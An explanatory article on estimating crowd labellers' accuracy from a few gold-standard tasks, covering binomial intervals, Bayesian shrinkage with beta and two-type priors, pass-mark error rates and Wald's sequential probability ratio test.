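# Estimating Annotator Ability from a Few Gold-Standard Tasks

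## Gold tasks and the problem of few observations

Data labellers answer questions about items, such as whether an email is spam or which of two translations reads better, so that a researcher or a computer can use the answers. Buyers send much of this work to large pools of people online, whom they have never met and whose answers vary a good deal in quality. They usually check quality with gold tasks, whose correct answers they already know, and use a worker's score on these to estimate how well that worker does on other tasks. But many workers answer only a few gold tasks, and a very good worker and a rather poor one will both often get two out of three right. The statistical problem is to determine how much the buyer can learn about a worker from such a score, and how the buyer should act when the score provides little information.

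People label the examples that AI models learn from, and they grade the output of finished models. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) counted 2,667 labelling jobs, mostly of these two kinds, in 1,603 papers on language processing. People also judge which of two AI responses is better. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) describe how developers use these preference labels to train chat models towards the responses people prefer.

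### How labelling work is organised

The buyer is called the requester. In the arrangement that Hettiachchi, Kostakos and Goncalves (2021), in *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing*, set out, the requester posts tasks with instructions and a price on a platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, Prolific or Toloka. Workers who meet the entry conditions pick the tasks up, more or less first come, first served. The requester can approve or reject the answers, and the platform passes on the payment and keeps a fee. Pay per answer is typically a few cents. (Platforms often use "task" for a whole page of items. In the statistical theory a task is one item that needs one answer, and the difference matters when one compares counts across studies.)

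Since a single worker will not be right every time, requesters usually buy several answers to the same task from different people and combine them, most simply by majority vote. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) studied a large project of this kind, in which workers wrote questions and answers about photographs and three other workers voted on whether each pair fitted its picture. A majority vote gives every answer equal weight. Jin, Carman and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing Quality Control* that this is a serious weakness when each item has only a few answers. This weakness is one reason to find out which workers are better.

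Gold tasks supply that knowledge, and requesters give them in two ways. An entry quiz consists only of gold tasks, and a worker must reach a minimum score to start. Alternatively, the requester hides gold tasks among the ordinary tasks, which have unknown answers and need labels, and keeps scoring as the work goes on. Many projects do both. A quiz has to cover the kinds of items in the real work and be hard enough that nobody passes without understanding the instructions. Hidden gold tasks detect workers who pass the quiz and then stop trying, but the requester keeps paying for answers it already has. Removing workers who fail hidden gold tasks is also expensive because, according to Jin and colleagues, the platform typically throws away everything they have done and other workers have to redo it.

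### Ability as one number and as a table

A worker's ability is the probability that the worker answers a task of a given kind correctly. It is defined for each kind of task because the same person may be right half the time when judging the mood of a text and 80% of the time when sorting pictures. Difficulty also matters within one kind of task. *How Many Workers to Ask?* (2014) reports that good and bad workers differed very little on easy items but clearly on harder ones, so a set of easy gold tasks would barely help a requester distinguish them.

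Even for one kind of task, a single number can hide a lot. Suppose that a fifth of a batch of emails is spam, and that two workers each get 80% of a long run of gold emails right. Worker A has simply answered "legitimate" every time. Worker B makes mistakes at the same rate on both sorts of email. The table of how often each true class receives each label, known as a confusion matrix, separates them at once:

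| True class | A answers "spam" | A answers "legitimate" | B answers "spam" | B answers "legitimate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0% | 100% | 80% | 20% |
| Legitimate | 0% | 100% | 20% | 80% |

A's labels carry no information about which emails are spam, while B's are quite useful. Dawid and Skene introduced this way of describing a worker in 1979, and most later statistical models of labelling build on theirs.

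The table's drawback is that it has many quantities to estimate. Each row sums to one, so with K possible answers a worker has K(K − 1) free entries: two for a yes-or-no task, six for three answers, and ninety for ten. Jin and colleagues mention a task in which workers sorted photographs into 120 breeds of dog, where a full table would have 14,280 free entries per worker. Many models therefore use a simpler description. The one-coin model assumes that a worker is equally accurate on every class, so it needs only a single ability for each worker. The two-coin model keeps both rows of a yes-or-no table.

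Each row of a worker's table also needs its own gold tasks. Ten gold emails drawn from the batch above would include about two spam messages, and with two messages the estimated share of spam a worker catches can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Venanzi, Guiver and colleagues (2014), in *Community-Based Bayesian Aggregation Models for Crowdsourcing*, found that a separate table for each worker becomes ineffective when workers supply too few labels, and proposed grouping similar workers so that each worker's estimate also draws on the others' labels. With newer data, Huang and colleagues fitted a three-by-three table to each of 227 people who had compared AI responses, and some had extremely low estimated reliability, mainly because they had labelled very little. Those estimates came from agreement among workers rather than gold tasks, but too little data causes the same problem in both settings.

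### Why records are short

A worker's record consists of the number of gold tasks answered and the number answered correctly. Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran (2014), in *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms*, give the standard illustration of why both numbers are needed. One worker gets 1 of 3 tasks wrong and another gets 10 of 30 wrong. The best guess at the error rate is one third for both, but the first worker may just have been unlucky. Someone who is right 90% of the time will make at least one mistake in three tasks about 27% of the time, but will make ten or more mistakes in thirty tasks less than 0.05% of the time.

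Thirty gold tasks per worker would largely solve the problem, but they are hard to obtain, first because someone with expertise has to produce the answers. A rough figure for the upper end of the cost comes from Kunilovskaya and colleagues, who needed reference answers to 26 questions about each of 72 labelling jobs in published papers. Twelve people, from master's students to professors, did the work, with two independent readings of each job and discussion of every disagreement. The staff time cost about €6,300, or roughly €3.40 per reference answer. Reading research papers is slow, and gold for photographs of faces would be cheaper, but €3.40 is still far more than a few cents. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that preference labels often have no correct answer, so for them money may not even help.

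Gold tasks also become less useful over time, because workers talk to each other and a task they recognise as gold no longer measures their ability. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) describes how tasks from a small gold pool get repeated and workers flag the repeats. Workers can then do very well on the gold tasks while still making mistakes on the ordinary ones, which is worse for the requester than having no score at all. Joglekar and colleagues conclude that requesters have to change their gold tasks frequently, and so pay the experts again. Software can generate more gold automatically for some kinds of task, and *How Many Workers to Ask?* proposes starting with a small expert set and using the crowd's combined answers to enlarge it.

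Workers may also leave after only a few tasks. Bragg, Mausam and Weld report in *Optimal Testing for Crowd Workers* that requesters typically make 10–30% of each worker's tasks gold. At those rates, a worker who leaves after twenty tasks has answered between two and six gold tasks. In the photograph project, the busiest fifth of workers did roughly 90% of the work. Counts from Hata and colleagues imply that the other four fifths completed, on average, about 23 pages of image descriptions, three pages of question writing or two pages of checking, depending on the task. Each checking page held 50 votes, so the average checker in this group gave about a hundred answers. If one in ten were gold, that worker's record would contain about ten gold answers.

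Many workers never submit a page. In *The Impact of Task Abandonment in Crowdsourcing*, Han, Roitero and colleagues (2021) logged a project in which 1,157 workers completed document-relevance tasks and 4,104 started but gave up. Those who gave up did significantly worse work than those who finished, which suggests that workers with very short histories are not a random sample of the pool. Requesters usually cannot check this because they never see abandoned work. Quality checks were among the factors that affected whether people stayed, so a requester who adds gold tasks to collect more observations per worker may cause some workers to quit sooner and leave fewer observations.

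### Three decisions that rest on the estimate

The most drastic use of a worker's record is to decide whether to admit or remove them. This choice is all-or-nothing and hard to undo, because a removed worker answers no more gold tasks and so can't make up for an unlucky start. The worker loses income, and the requester may lose a good labeller. Joglekar and colleagues add that a requester who fires many good workers gets a bad reputation and finds it harder to attract others later.

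The requester then has to decide how much to count each label from the remaining workers. A majority vote counts all labels equally, while a weighted vote gives more influence to workers with higher estimated ability. Mistakes in weighting are milder than mistakes in removing workers, because a slightly wrong weight does little harm and the requester can recompute it when new evidence arrives. The two decisions overlap, since giving a worker's labels zero weight has the same effect as removing the worker. *Cheaper and Better* (2015) starts with a pool of workers who have each answered a few gold questions and looks for the subset, up to a maximum number of workers per task, whose combined answer is most accurate. It was motivated by the question of whether hiring more workers necessarily gives a better result.

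The remaining decision, which often gets the least thought, is how many more gold tasks to give and to whom. Bragg and colleagues call the flat percentage arbitrary and a waste of budget. Another gold task is worth giving only if some possible answer would change what the requester does next, such as removing the worker or adjusting a weight. Hardly any answer would change what the requester does about a worker with a long and excellent record, but almost any would for a newcomer who has got two out of three right.

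The same estimate can call for different actions depending on how many gold tasks it is based on. Two right out of three and twenty right out of thirty both come to 67%. If the job needs workers who are right at least 80% of the time, twenty out of thirty is decent grounds for removing a worker, while two out of three is a reason to keep the worker on, weight their labels cautiously and test again.

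### Fixed ability and independent answers

The basic theory treats a worker as a biased coin. It assumes that the worker's ability stays fixed on the job and that answers are independent, so a mistake on one task doesn't change the chance of a mistake on another. Under these assumptions, the order of right and wrong answers carries no information about ability, so a requester needs to keep only the two numbers in the record. When several workers label the same item, their mistakes must also be independent of one another, given the true answer.

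The best support for fixed ability comes from the photograph project. Among workers who completed at least 100 pages, those who checked other people's questions agreed with the majority 88.1% of the time at the start and 89.0% at the end, and individual workers' rates changed by about 3 percentage points on average. Hata and colleagues also varied the standard for accepting work in an experiment with 1,134 people. Wherever the standard was set, workers above it continued at their usual level and those below it tended to leave. The researchers could predict a worker's accuracy in the last tenth of their career from their first five pages, with an average error of 3.4 percentage points. This does not prove that five gold tasks are enough, because five checking pages contain 250 votes, and the analysis of long careers excludes workers who left early and so have short records.

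Ability is less likely to stay constant when workers learn from the gold tasks. In the study of visible gold by Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, workers drew boxes around faces in photographs, and periodically telling them how they had done on gold items made their boxes more accurate. With that design, a worker's early results underestimate their current ability. Accuracy also fell as the number of faces in a picture rose, so a worker's score depended partly on which pictures they happened to get.

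Varying task difficulty also undermines the assumption that workers' errors are independent, because several workers may get the same hard task wrong. Joglekar and colleagues make this assumption, which they say requires that workers not collude and that tasks be equally hard. They expected the correlation caused by varying difficulty to be small, and found their methods still useful on real data where independence fails, but the correlation need not be small everywhere. If three workers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority answer will be wrong on about 10% of yes-or-no items. If all their errors fall on the same difficult items, the majority will be wrong on 20%, no better than one worker alone. Each worker's gold record would look the same in either case.

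## What a few right and wrong answers show about ability

When ability is fixed and answers are independent, a worker's ability determines how probable each possible score is. Write p for the ability. The probability that the worker gets exactly k gold tasks right out of n is

C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k answers are the right ones. This is the binomial distribution. A requester has the reverse problem, because the score is known and the ability is not. The same formula helps here too, since it gives the probability of the observed score at every possible ability. Statisticians call it the likelihood when they use it this way.

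Two right out of three is a common score across a wide range of abilities. Workers with ability 0.5 or 0.8 get it 38% of the time, and workers with ability 0.9 get it 24% of the time. Twenty right out of thirty narrows the range much more. Workers with ability 2/3 get that score 15% of the time, compared with 3% for ability 0.5, 4% for ability 0.8 and 0.04% for ability 0.9.

The likelihood is highest at k/n, the share of gold tasks the worker got right. Treating this share as the true ability gives the plug-in estimate. It is correct on average over many workers of the same ability, but it can be far off for a single short record. Someone with ability 0.8 has a 51% chance of getting the first three tasks right, which gives an estimate of 1, and a 4% chance of missing the first two, which gives an estimate of 0. Maximum likelihood, the principle behind the plug-in estimate, also produced the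 reliabilities below 0.4 that Huang and colleagues found, mostly for workers with few labels. The average reliability was 0.646.

A confidence interval shows how far off the estimate might be. The usual textbook interval, k/n plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable when an annotator has answered only a few tasks. For two right out of three it runs from 0.13 to 1.20, although ability can't exceed 1, and for three out of three it has zero width. The Wilson interval avoids both problems by including every ability p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of k/n, where the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), is calculated from p instead of k/n.

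In the example from Joglekar and colleagues, the 95% Wilson interval for the accuracy of the worker with 1 of 3 tasks wrong runs from about 0.21 to 0.94, so the worker could be flipping a coin or be an expert. For the worker with 10 of 30 wrong, it runs from 0.49 to 0.81. That range is still fairly wide, and halving it would take about four times as many tasks, because the width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of tasks. The Wilson interval is also only a rough approximation when a worker has done very few tasks. For a worker who gets both of the first two tasks wrong, its upper limit is 0.66, while an interval based on exact binomial probabilities extends to 0.84.

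### Using what is known about other workers

These intervals use only the worker's own answers. But a requester who has already had hundreds of people do the same job knows roughly how good such workers are, and a newcomer probably comes from a similar crowd. Bayesian statistics uses this knowledge in the form of a prior, the distribution of ability that the requester assumes before seeing any of the worker's answers. The most convenient prior here is the beta distribution. It has two parameters, a and b, and its density at ability p is proportional to

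pᵃ⁻¹ × (1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹

Its mean is a/(a + b), and the larger a + b is, the more tightly abilities cluster around that mean. To update the prior, the requester multiplies it by the likelihood and rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one. A record of k right and n − k wrong has a likelihood proportional to pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, so the exponents simply add:

pᵃ⁺ᵏ⁻¹ × (1 − p)ᵇ⁺ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹

This is another beta distribution, with parameters a + k and b + n − k. It is the posterior, the distribution of the worker's ability given the record. Each right answer adds one to a, and each wrong answer adds one to b. *A Design Calculus for δ-margin Majority Voting* (2021) uses the same rule to revise an estimate of workers' accuracy as votes come in.

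Suppose that abilities in a pool follow a Beta(8, 2) distribution, with mean 0.80 and standard deviation 0.12. If a new worker misses the first two gold tasks, the posterior for that worker's ability is Beta(8, 4). Its mean is 8/12, or 0.67, while the plug-in estimate is 0. The requester should still be very unsure about this worker, since 95% of the posterior lies between 0.39 and 0.89. Other short records compare as follows.

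| Record | Plug-in estimate | 95% Wilson interval | Posterior mean | Chance that ability is above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No answers yet | none | none | 0.80 | 56% |
| 0 of 2 right | 0 | 0 to 0.66 | 0.67 | 16% |
| 2 of 3 right | 0.67 | 0.21 to 0.94 | 0.77 | 44% |
| 3 of 3 right | 1.00 | 0.44 to 1.00 | 0.85 | 73% |
| 20 of 30 right | 0.67 | 0.49 to 0.81 | 0.70 | 7% |

The posterior mean is (a + k)/(a + b + n), so the prior counts as much as a + b real answers. Beta(8, 2) is worth ten answers, eight right and two wrong. (A tutorial from Stan, a statistical software project, subtracts one from each parameter, so that a flat prior counts as no answers and Beta(8, 2) as eight.) With this prior, the posterior mean after n gold tasks is a weighted average of the worker's own share of right answers, with weight n/(n + 10), and the pool's mean of 0.80, with weight 10/(n + 10). Moving the estimate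 towards the pool's mean is called shrinkage, and the effect is strong after two answers and slight after a hundred.

In a good pool, a wrong answer moves the estimate more than a right one because the requester already expected right answers. One right answer raises an estimate of 0.80 to 0.82, while one wrong answer lowers it to 0.73. It takes four right answers to make up for a wrong one.

Researchers often choose such a prior by hand. For *E³mo-Bench* (2026), Gao, Jia and colleagues collected 35,639 comparisons of the emotions in pairs of videos and gave each worker a Beta(10, 2) prior, with mean 0.83. They modelled the chance that a worker responds to the videos instead of guessing, which is not quite ability. They added the prior to keep the estimates for workers with few comparisons from collapsing to 0 or 1. *Statistical Decision Making for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowd Labeling*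 (2014) recommends Beta(4, 1), with mean 0.80, when the true distribution is unknown. In its simulations of 100 workers, drawn from pools with mean abilities between 0.71 and 0.89, the final labels were about as accurate with Beta(4, 1) as with the correct prior.

That result concerns the accuracy of the combined labels. An individual worker's estimate is more sensitive to the choice of prior. If a worker gets the first two gold tasks wrong, the estimate falls to 0.67 under Beta(8, 2) but to 0.57 under Beta(4, 1), although both priors have the same mean. *Truth Inference at Scale* (2019) tested priors of different strengths on real labels. Average accuracy across 19 datasets rose steeply as the prior got stronger, because a stronger prior steadied the estimates for workers who had labelled very few items, but beyond a certain strength it hardly changed. A requester can therefore improve the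 combined labels a good deal by using a reasonably strong prior, but choosing its exact strength is less important.

### Learning the prior from the pool

A requester can also estimate the prior from the scores of the workers already in the pool, an approach known as empirical Bayes. Scores vary more than abilities do, because some workers are lucky on their gold tasks and others are unlucky. For a worker with ability p, luck alone gives the score a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The variance of scores across the pool is the variance of ability plus the average of this binomial noise, so the requester has to subtract that average to estimate how much ability varies.

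In a Beta(8, 2) pool where everyone answers five gold tasks, ability has a variance of 0.0145 and luck adds an average of 0.0291. Luck therefore accounts for two thirds of the scores' total variance of 0.0436. The shrinkage formula gives the pool average the same weight, 10/(10 + 5), so an estimate should shrink in proportion to the share of variance that comes from luck. With ten gold tasks, that share falls to half, and with thirty it falls to a quarter.

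| Right out of 5 | Share of workers | Plug-in estimate | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 33% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 18% | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 7% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 2% | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0.3% | 0 | 0.53 |

To run the calculation in reverse, suppose a requester scores 500 workers on n = 5 gold tasks each and finds a mean m of 0.80 and a variance of 0.0436. The noise is approximately m(1 − m)/n, or 0.032, and subtracting it from the variance leaves 0.0116. This approximation slightly overstates the noise when workers differ in ability. Dividing the remainder by 1 − 1/n corrects for this and gives a variance of ability v of 0.0145. For a beta distribution, a + b equals m(1 − m)/v − 1, which is about 10 here. Since the mean is 0.80, a is about 8 and b is about 2.

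This works well only for large pools. The estimated variance of ability has a standard error of about 0.003 with 500 workers, but about 0.013 with 30. The latter is nearly as large as the variance itself, so the requester could easily conclude that the workers are all equally good or that they differ enormously.

Shrinkage reduces error considerably. In the Beta(8, 2) pool with five gold tasks per worker, the plug-in estimate has a root-mean-square error of 17 percentage points. Ignoring the gold tasks and assuming that every worker has ability 0.80, the pool mean, gives a smaller error of 12 points. Shrunk estimates combine the pool mean with each worker's gold-task score and have an error of 10 points. The plug-in estimate is more accurate than the pool mean only when workers have answered more than ten gold tasks each, because the prior counts as much as ten answers.

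Baseball provides a well-known test with real people, because a player's later performance shows which early estimate was closer. The Stan tutorial uses data on 18 players from the 1970 season, which the statisticians Efron and Morris published in 1975. Each player had batted 45 times, with success rates from 0.16 to 0.40. The tutorial fits a beta prior to the group, which narrows the range of estimates to 0.22 to 0.32. Over the rest of the season, all eight players who had started above the group average did worse, and nine of the ten who had started below it did better. Based on the tutorial's counts, the raw rates differed from the players' later rates by 5.9 percentage points on average, and the shrunk estimates by 3.4.

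A single average for all 18 players, which treats them as equally good, predicted the rest of the season about as well as the shrunk estimates did, and far better than each player's own average. Each player had 45 trials, many more than most workers have gold tasks, and this was barely enough to show that the players differed at all. Data labellers probably vary more in ability than professional baseball players, who are all highly selected, so gold records of the same length should be more informative.

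With only 18 players, the strength of the prior was also very uncertain, and the data were compatible with a prior worth anywhere from about 25 to more than 200 answers. Empirical Bayes picks a single value and treats it as known. A hierarchical model treats the prior's mean and strength as unknown, gives them broad priors of their own, and averages over the values that fit the data. The estimates for individual workers then reflect the uncertainty about the pool.

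In *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model of Crowdsourced Relevance Coding*, Carpenter (2011) fitted such a model to data from 762 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who had judged whether documents were relevant to a search. Experts had supplied gold answers for 2,275 of the 19,033 items, and workers had given 13,749 labels on these, an average of 18 each. The model also used the labels on the remaining items. It gave each worker one accuracy for relevant documents and another for irrelevant ones, and learned a separate prior for each kind of accuracy. Carpenter plotted the posteriors of 16 workers who had given between 5 and 7,438 labels. The accuracies of workers with few labels could have been almost anything, and the estimates became steadily more certain as the number of labels grew.

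The workers in that pool differed a great deal, and many did no better than chance, so the model learned weak priors, each equivalent to fewer than about five answers. In such a mixed pool, a worker's first few answers should count for much more than under Beta(8, 2). With a prior that has the same mean of 0.80 but is equivalent to only four answers, getting the first two tasks wrong would lower the estimate to 0.53.

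The workers used to learn the prior also have to resemble the ones it is applied to. People who abandon a job do worse work on average than those who finish, so a prior learned only from workers with long records will overestimate the ability of newcomers.

### A pool that contains guessers

Beta(8, 2) has a single peak, with most workers fairly close to the average, but some pools contain two distinct groups. In *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, Paun, Carpenter and colleagues (2018) found that shrinkage can be harmful in such pools. They fitted six models to four datasets without using gold answers, then checked the inferred labels against gold. Some models treated all workers as equally good, some estimated each worker separately, and some shrank each worker towards the group. However, on the smallest dataset, with 34 workers, shrinkage predicted new answers best, while separate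 estimates overfitted and did worse than treating all workers as equally good.

The ranking changed on the fourth dataset, whose labels came from Phrase Detectives, an online game in which players mark what the phrases in a text refer to. Half of the players had given 13 labels or fewer. Separate tables for each player produced labels that were 94% accurate, compared with 89% for the version with shrinkage and 88% for majority vote. A few excellent players had done most of the labelling, and many much weaker players had done the rest. Shrinking estimates towards the average of such a crowd makes the best players look worse than they are. Paun and colleagues suggest a prior with more than one peak for pools like this.

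The simplest prior of this kind has two types of worker. Suppose 10% of workers guess on yes-or-no tasks, with ability 0.5, and the other 90% are capable, with ability 0.85. (Among the Phrase Detectives players, seven who had admitted to spamming had a median accuracy of 55%, and nineteen established good players had a median of 89%.) Of 1,000 new workers, about 50 of the 100 guessers and 135 of the 900 capable workers will miss the first gold task, so a worker who misses it has a 27% chance (50/185) of being a guesser. About 25 guessers and 20 capable workers will also miss the second, which raises the probability to 55%. A third straight miss raises it to 80%.

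Odds are convenient for this. At the start, the odds that a worker is a guesser are 1 to 9. A guesser misses half the time and a capable worker misses 15% of the time, so each miss multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.15, or 3.3. Each right answer multiplies them by 0.5/0.85, or 0.59, so it takes two or three right answers to cancel one miss.

After two straight misses, the worker's expected ability is 0.66 in the two-type pool, almost the same as the 0.67 in the Beta(8, 2) pool. In the Beta(8, 2) pool, the worker is most likely somewhat below average. But nobody in the two-type pool has an ability near 0.66, so the worker there is either a guesser whose labels are worthless or a good worker who has been unlucky, and a few more gold tasks will usually show which.

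How much a miss reveals therefore depends on how common guessers are and how rarely a capable worker makes the same mistake. The table shows the effect of changing one feature of the example at a time.

| Pool and gold tasks | Each miss multiplies the odds of a guesser by | Chance of a guesser after one miss | After two straight misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 3.3 | 27% | 55% |
| Only 2% of workers guess | 3.3 | 6% | 18% |
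| 40% of workers guess | 3.3 | 69% | 88% |
| Four possible answers, so guessers are right 25% of the time | 5 | 36% | 74% |
| Easy gold tasks, which capable workers get right 98% of the time | 25 | 74% | 99% |
| Hard gold tasks, which capable workers get right 65% of the time | 1.4 | 14% | 18% |

The common advice that a few early mistakes are weak evidence about a worker is thus only partly right. It holds for a single miss in a pool with few guessers, and for two misses if the gold tasks are hard. It fails when the gold tasks are so easy that anyone paying attention gets them right, or when many people in the pool guess. Such pools exist. Carpenter notes that in one widely used collection of Mechanical Turk data, nearly half of the labels came from spammers who had each labeled many items. Even in the Beta(8, 2) pool, which has no separate group of guessers, two opening misses cut the chance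 that a worker's ability is above 0.8 from 56% to 16%. But two misses don't show how low the ability is, and the plug-in estimate of 0 is wrong for practically everyone who receives it.

Which tasks a worker missed can matter as well as how many. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) defines a spammy worker as one whose answer does not depend on the item. Such a worker can still score well above 50%. In the earlier email example, worker A always answered "legitimate" and scored 80%, the same as worker B. But A misses every spam email, while B misses only one in five, so each missed spam email multiplies the odds that a worker is like A rather than B by five. Marking even one legitimate email as spam rules out a worker like A, who never answers "spam".

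These calculations also assume that answers are independent, so they count each miss as separate evidence. If a worker got two similar tasks wrong because they misread one sentence in the instructions, the two misses together provide little more evidence than one.

### Whether an early mistake counts less than a late one

Suppose one worker misses the first two gold tasks and gets the next eight right, while another gets the first eight right and misses the last two. If ability p is fixed and answers are independent, each sequence has probability p⁸(1 − p)², because the same ten factors are multiplied in a different order. Any prior therefore gives both workers the same posterior. In the Beta(8, 2) pool, both have an estimated ability of 16/20, or 0.80. In the pool with guessers, each has a 2% probability of being a guesser.

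The first worker's estimate falls from 0.80 to 0.67 and then climbs back, while the second's rises to 0.89 and then falls to 0.80. An early miss moves the estimate further when it happens because there are fewer other answers, but once all ten answers are in, it counts exactly as much as a late one.

A requester who wants to discount early mistakes therefore has to give up one of the assumptions. If workers learn as they go, their first answers should get less weight in an estimate of how well they will do next. Differences in difficulty justify discounting early mistakes only if the requester puts the hard gold tasks first. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter say it is typically wrong to assume that all items are equally difficult, and a miss on a hard item is weaker evidence of low ability than a miss on an easy one, regardless of when the worker saw it.

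Even when a worker's ability is fixed, the requester can respond differently to early mistakes than to later ones. After a worker misses the first two gold tasks, a few more could still change the estimate a lot. In the Beta(8, 2) pool, five right answers in a row would raise it from 0.67 to 0.76. If the worker already has 20 right out of 30, the same five answers would raise it only from 0.70 to 0.73, so the requester has less reason to wait for more answers.

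## Pass marks, removal rules and the loss of capable workers

Most requesters set a pass mark, the share of gold tasks a worker must get right to start or continue, and remove anyone who falls below it without waiting to see how their record develops. A pass mark is a statistical test, so it can lead to removing a worker whose true ability is above the level the requester wanted to enforce (a false removal) or admitting one whose ability is below it.

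A requester who wants to keep workers with an ability of 0.8 or more might require at least 4 correct answers out of 5. A worker of ability p gets four or five answers right with probability p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p). The table compares this rule with three others.

| Pass mark | Ability 0.9 | Ability 0.8 | Ability 0.6 | Ability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 99% | 94% | 68% | 50% |
| 4 of 5 | 92% | 74% | 34% | 19% |
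| 5 of 5 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 3% |
| 16 of 20 | 96% | 63% | 5% | 0.6% |

Under the 4-of-5 rule, 8% of workers with ability 0.9 fail, and 19% of people who guess on yes-or-no tasks pass. Requiring all five correct answers excludes nearly all the guessers but also 41% of the workers with ability 0.9. To reduce both errors, the requester needs more gold tasks. Twenty tasks with the same 80% mark separate good workers from guessers very well, but they still fail 37% of workers whose ability is exactly 0.8, because those workers' scores fall on both sides of the mark. A requester who wants to keep people of ability 0.8 has to set the mark below 80%.

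A rule's effect on a whole pool depends on the abilities of the workers in it. In the Beta(8, 2) pool, where ability averages 0.80, about 564 of every 1,000 workers are above 0.8. The 4-of-5 rule removes 275 workers, and 65 of them, almost a quarter, are false removals. It admits the other 725, including 226 who are below 0.8. These 226 are about half of all the workers below that level, although many of them are only slightly below it.

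Requesters rarely choose pass marks by calculations like these. Bragg and colleagues looked at three research projects that had collected training data on how the things named in a sentence are related. One project removed workers who scored below 67%, another used 80% and the third used 85%. None of the papers described how to work out a pass mark.

A method from factory inspection improves on a single test with little extra testing. *Understanding Binomial Sequential Testing* (2005), a guide from RAC, the US Defense Department's Reliability Analysis Center, describes a plan that tests more items only when the first result is doubtful. A batch passes if at least 16 of 20 items work and fails if 13 or fewer do. If 14 or 15 work, the inspector tests 20 more and passes the batch if at least 33 of the 40 work. When 90% of items work, the second round raises the chance of accepting the batch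 from 95.7% to 98.2% and adds less than one item to the average number tested.

The same idea works with five gold tasks. If workers who get three right receive five more and must get them all right, the pass rate rises from 92% to 96% for workers with ability 0.9, but only from 19% to 20% for guessers.

### Checking after every gold task

Many requesters check a worker's running score repeatedly instead of once. Suppose a requester sets the pass mark at 80% accuracy and checks after every gold task from the fifth to the tenth. A worker whose true ability is 0.85 passes every check with probability 0.60. If the requester checks only after the tenth task, the same worker passes with probability 0.82.

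The difference arises because an 80% pass mark can require a higher score on a short record. A worker with two misses in nine tasks has a score of 78% and is removed, so staying past the ninth task takes at least eight right answers, or 89%. Two misses would be acceptable at the tenth task, but four fifths of the workers who would have finished with exactly eight out of ten would have made both misses before then and already been removed.

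| Gold tasks answered | Still in, with a check after every task from the fifth | Passes one check at this point |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 82% |
| 20 | 50% | 83% |
| 30 | 46% | 85% |

Most of the loss happens early, when a single answer moves the score a lot. Continual checks also remove more weak workers: someone with ability 0.6 survives ten tasks 7% of the time, compared with 17% under a single check. But a single check requiring nine correct answers out of ten would have about the same effect on both workers, passing the capable one 54% of the time and the weak one 5%. A requester who checks continually is therefore using a pass mark close to 90% while believing it is 80%.

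The running check also makes the order of the answers matter, although it should not under the basic assumptions. A worker who misses the first two tasks and would get the next eight right is removed at the fifth task, with three right out of five, while a worker who gets the first eight right and then misses two stays in.

### Wald's sequential test

Checking after every answer can avoid this problem if the limits allow for how little a short record shows. The method came out of weapons testing in the Second World War. Coleman recounts in *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* that the US Navy compared two projectile designs by firing them in pairs, and that the standard statistical advice was to fix the number of firings in advance, for example at 1,000. A Navy captain objected that an experienced officer could often see the answer after a few hundred. The statisticians Allen Wallis and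 Milton Friedman could not solve the problem and took it to Abraham Wald, who published the solution, the sequential probability ratio test, in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

The requester first chooses two abilities to tell apart, such as 0.85 for a capable worker and 0.5 for a guesser. The requester also sets a tolerated rate for each error, here 5% for removing a capable worker and 5% for accepting a guesser. Each answer to a gold task then changes a running total by the logarithm of its probability from the capable worker divided by its probability from the guesser. A correct answer adds ln(0.85/0.5), or 0.53. A miss adds ln(0.15/0.5), or −1.20, so one miss cancels a little over two correct answers.

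The requester accepts the worker when the total reaches ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, and removes the worker when it reaches −2.94. Between these limits, the worker gets another gold task. At the upper limit, the record is 19 times as probable for a capable worker as for a guesser, and at the lower limit it is 19 times as probable for a guesser.

Missing the first two gold tasks brings a worker's total to −2.41, which does not justify removal, but missing the third as well brings it to −3.61, which does.

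| Misses so far | Remove if right answers number at most | Accept once right answers reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no removal | 6 |
| 1 | no removal | 8 |
| 2 | no removal | 11 |
| 3 | 1 | 13 |
| 4 | 3 | 15 |

The share of right answers at which a worker is removed starts low and rises slowly towards 69%. A worker is removed with one right answer out of four, five out of ten or twelve out of twenty. The worker who misses two tasks and then gets eight right has a score of 1.84 and needs three more right answers to be accepted.

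The total usually jumps past a limit, so the real error rates are slightly below 5%. The test removes about 3% of capable workers and lets in about 4% of guessers. On average it takes about 11 gold tasks for a capable worker and 9 for a guesser. A fixed-length test needs 18 tasks, with a pass mark of 13, to keep both error rates under 5%. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever of the two abilities the worker has.

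That proof covers only the two chosen abilities. A worker with ability 0.7 gains about as much from right answers as they lose from wrong ones, so their total tends neither to rise nor to fall. Such a worker answers about 17 gold tasks on average and then has a roughly even chance of staying. The test is also slow when the two abilities are close. RAC gives an example with success rates of 0.905 and 0.819, where the test accepts a flawless record only after 20 successes, even though it tolerates errors of 12.8%.

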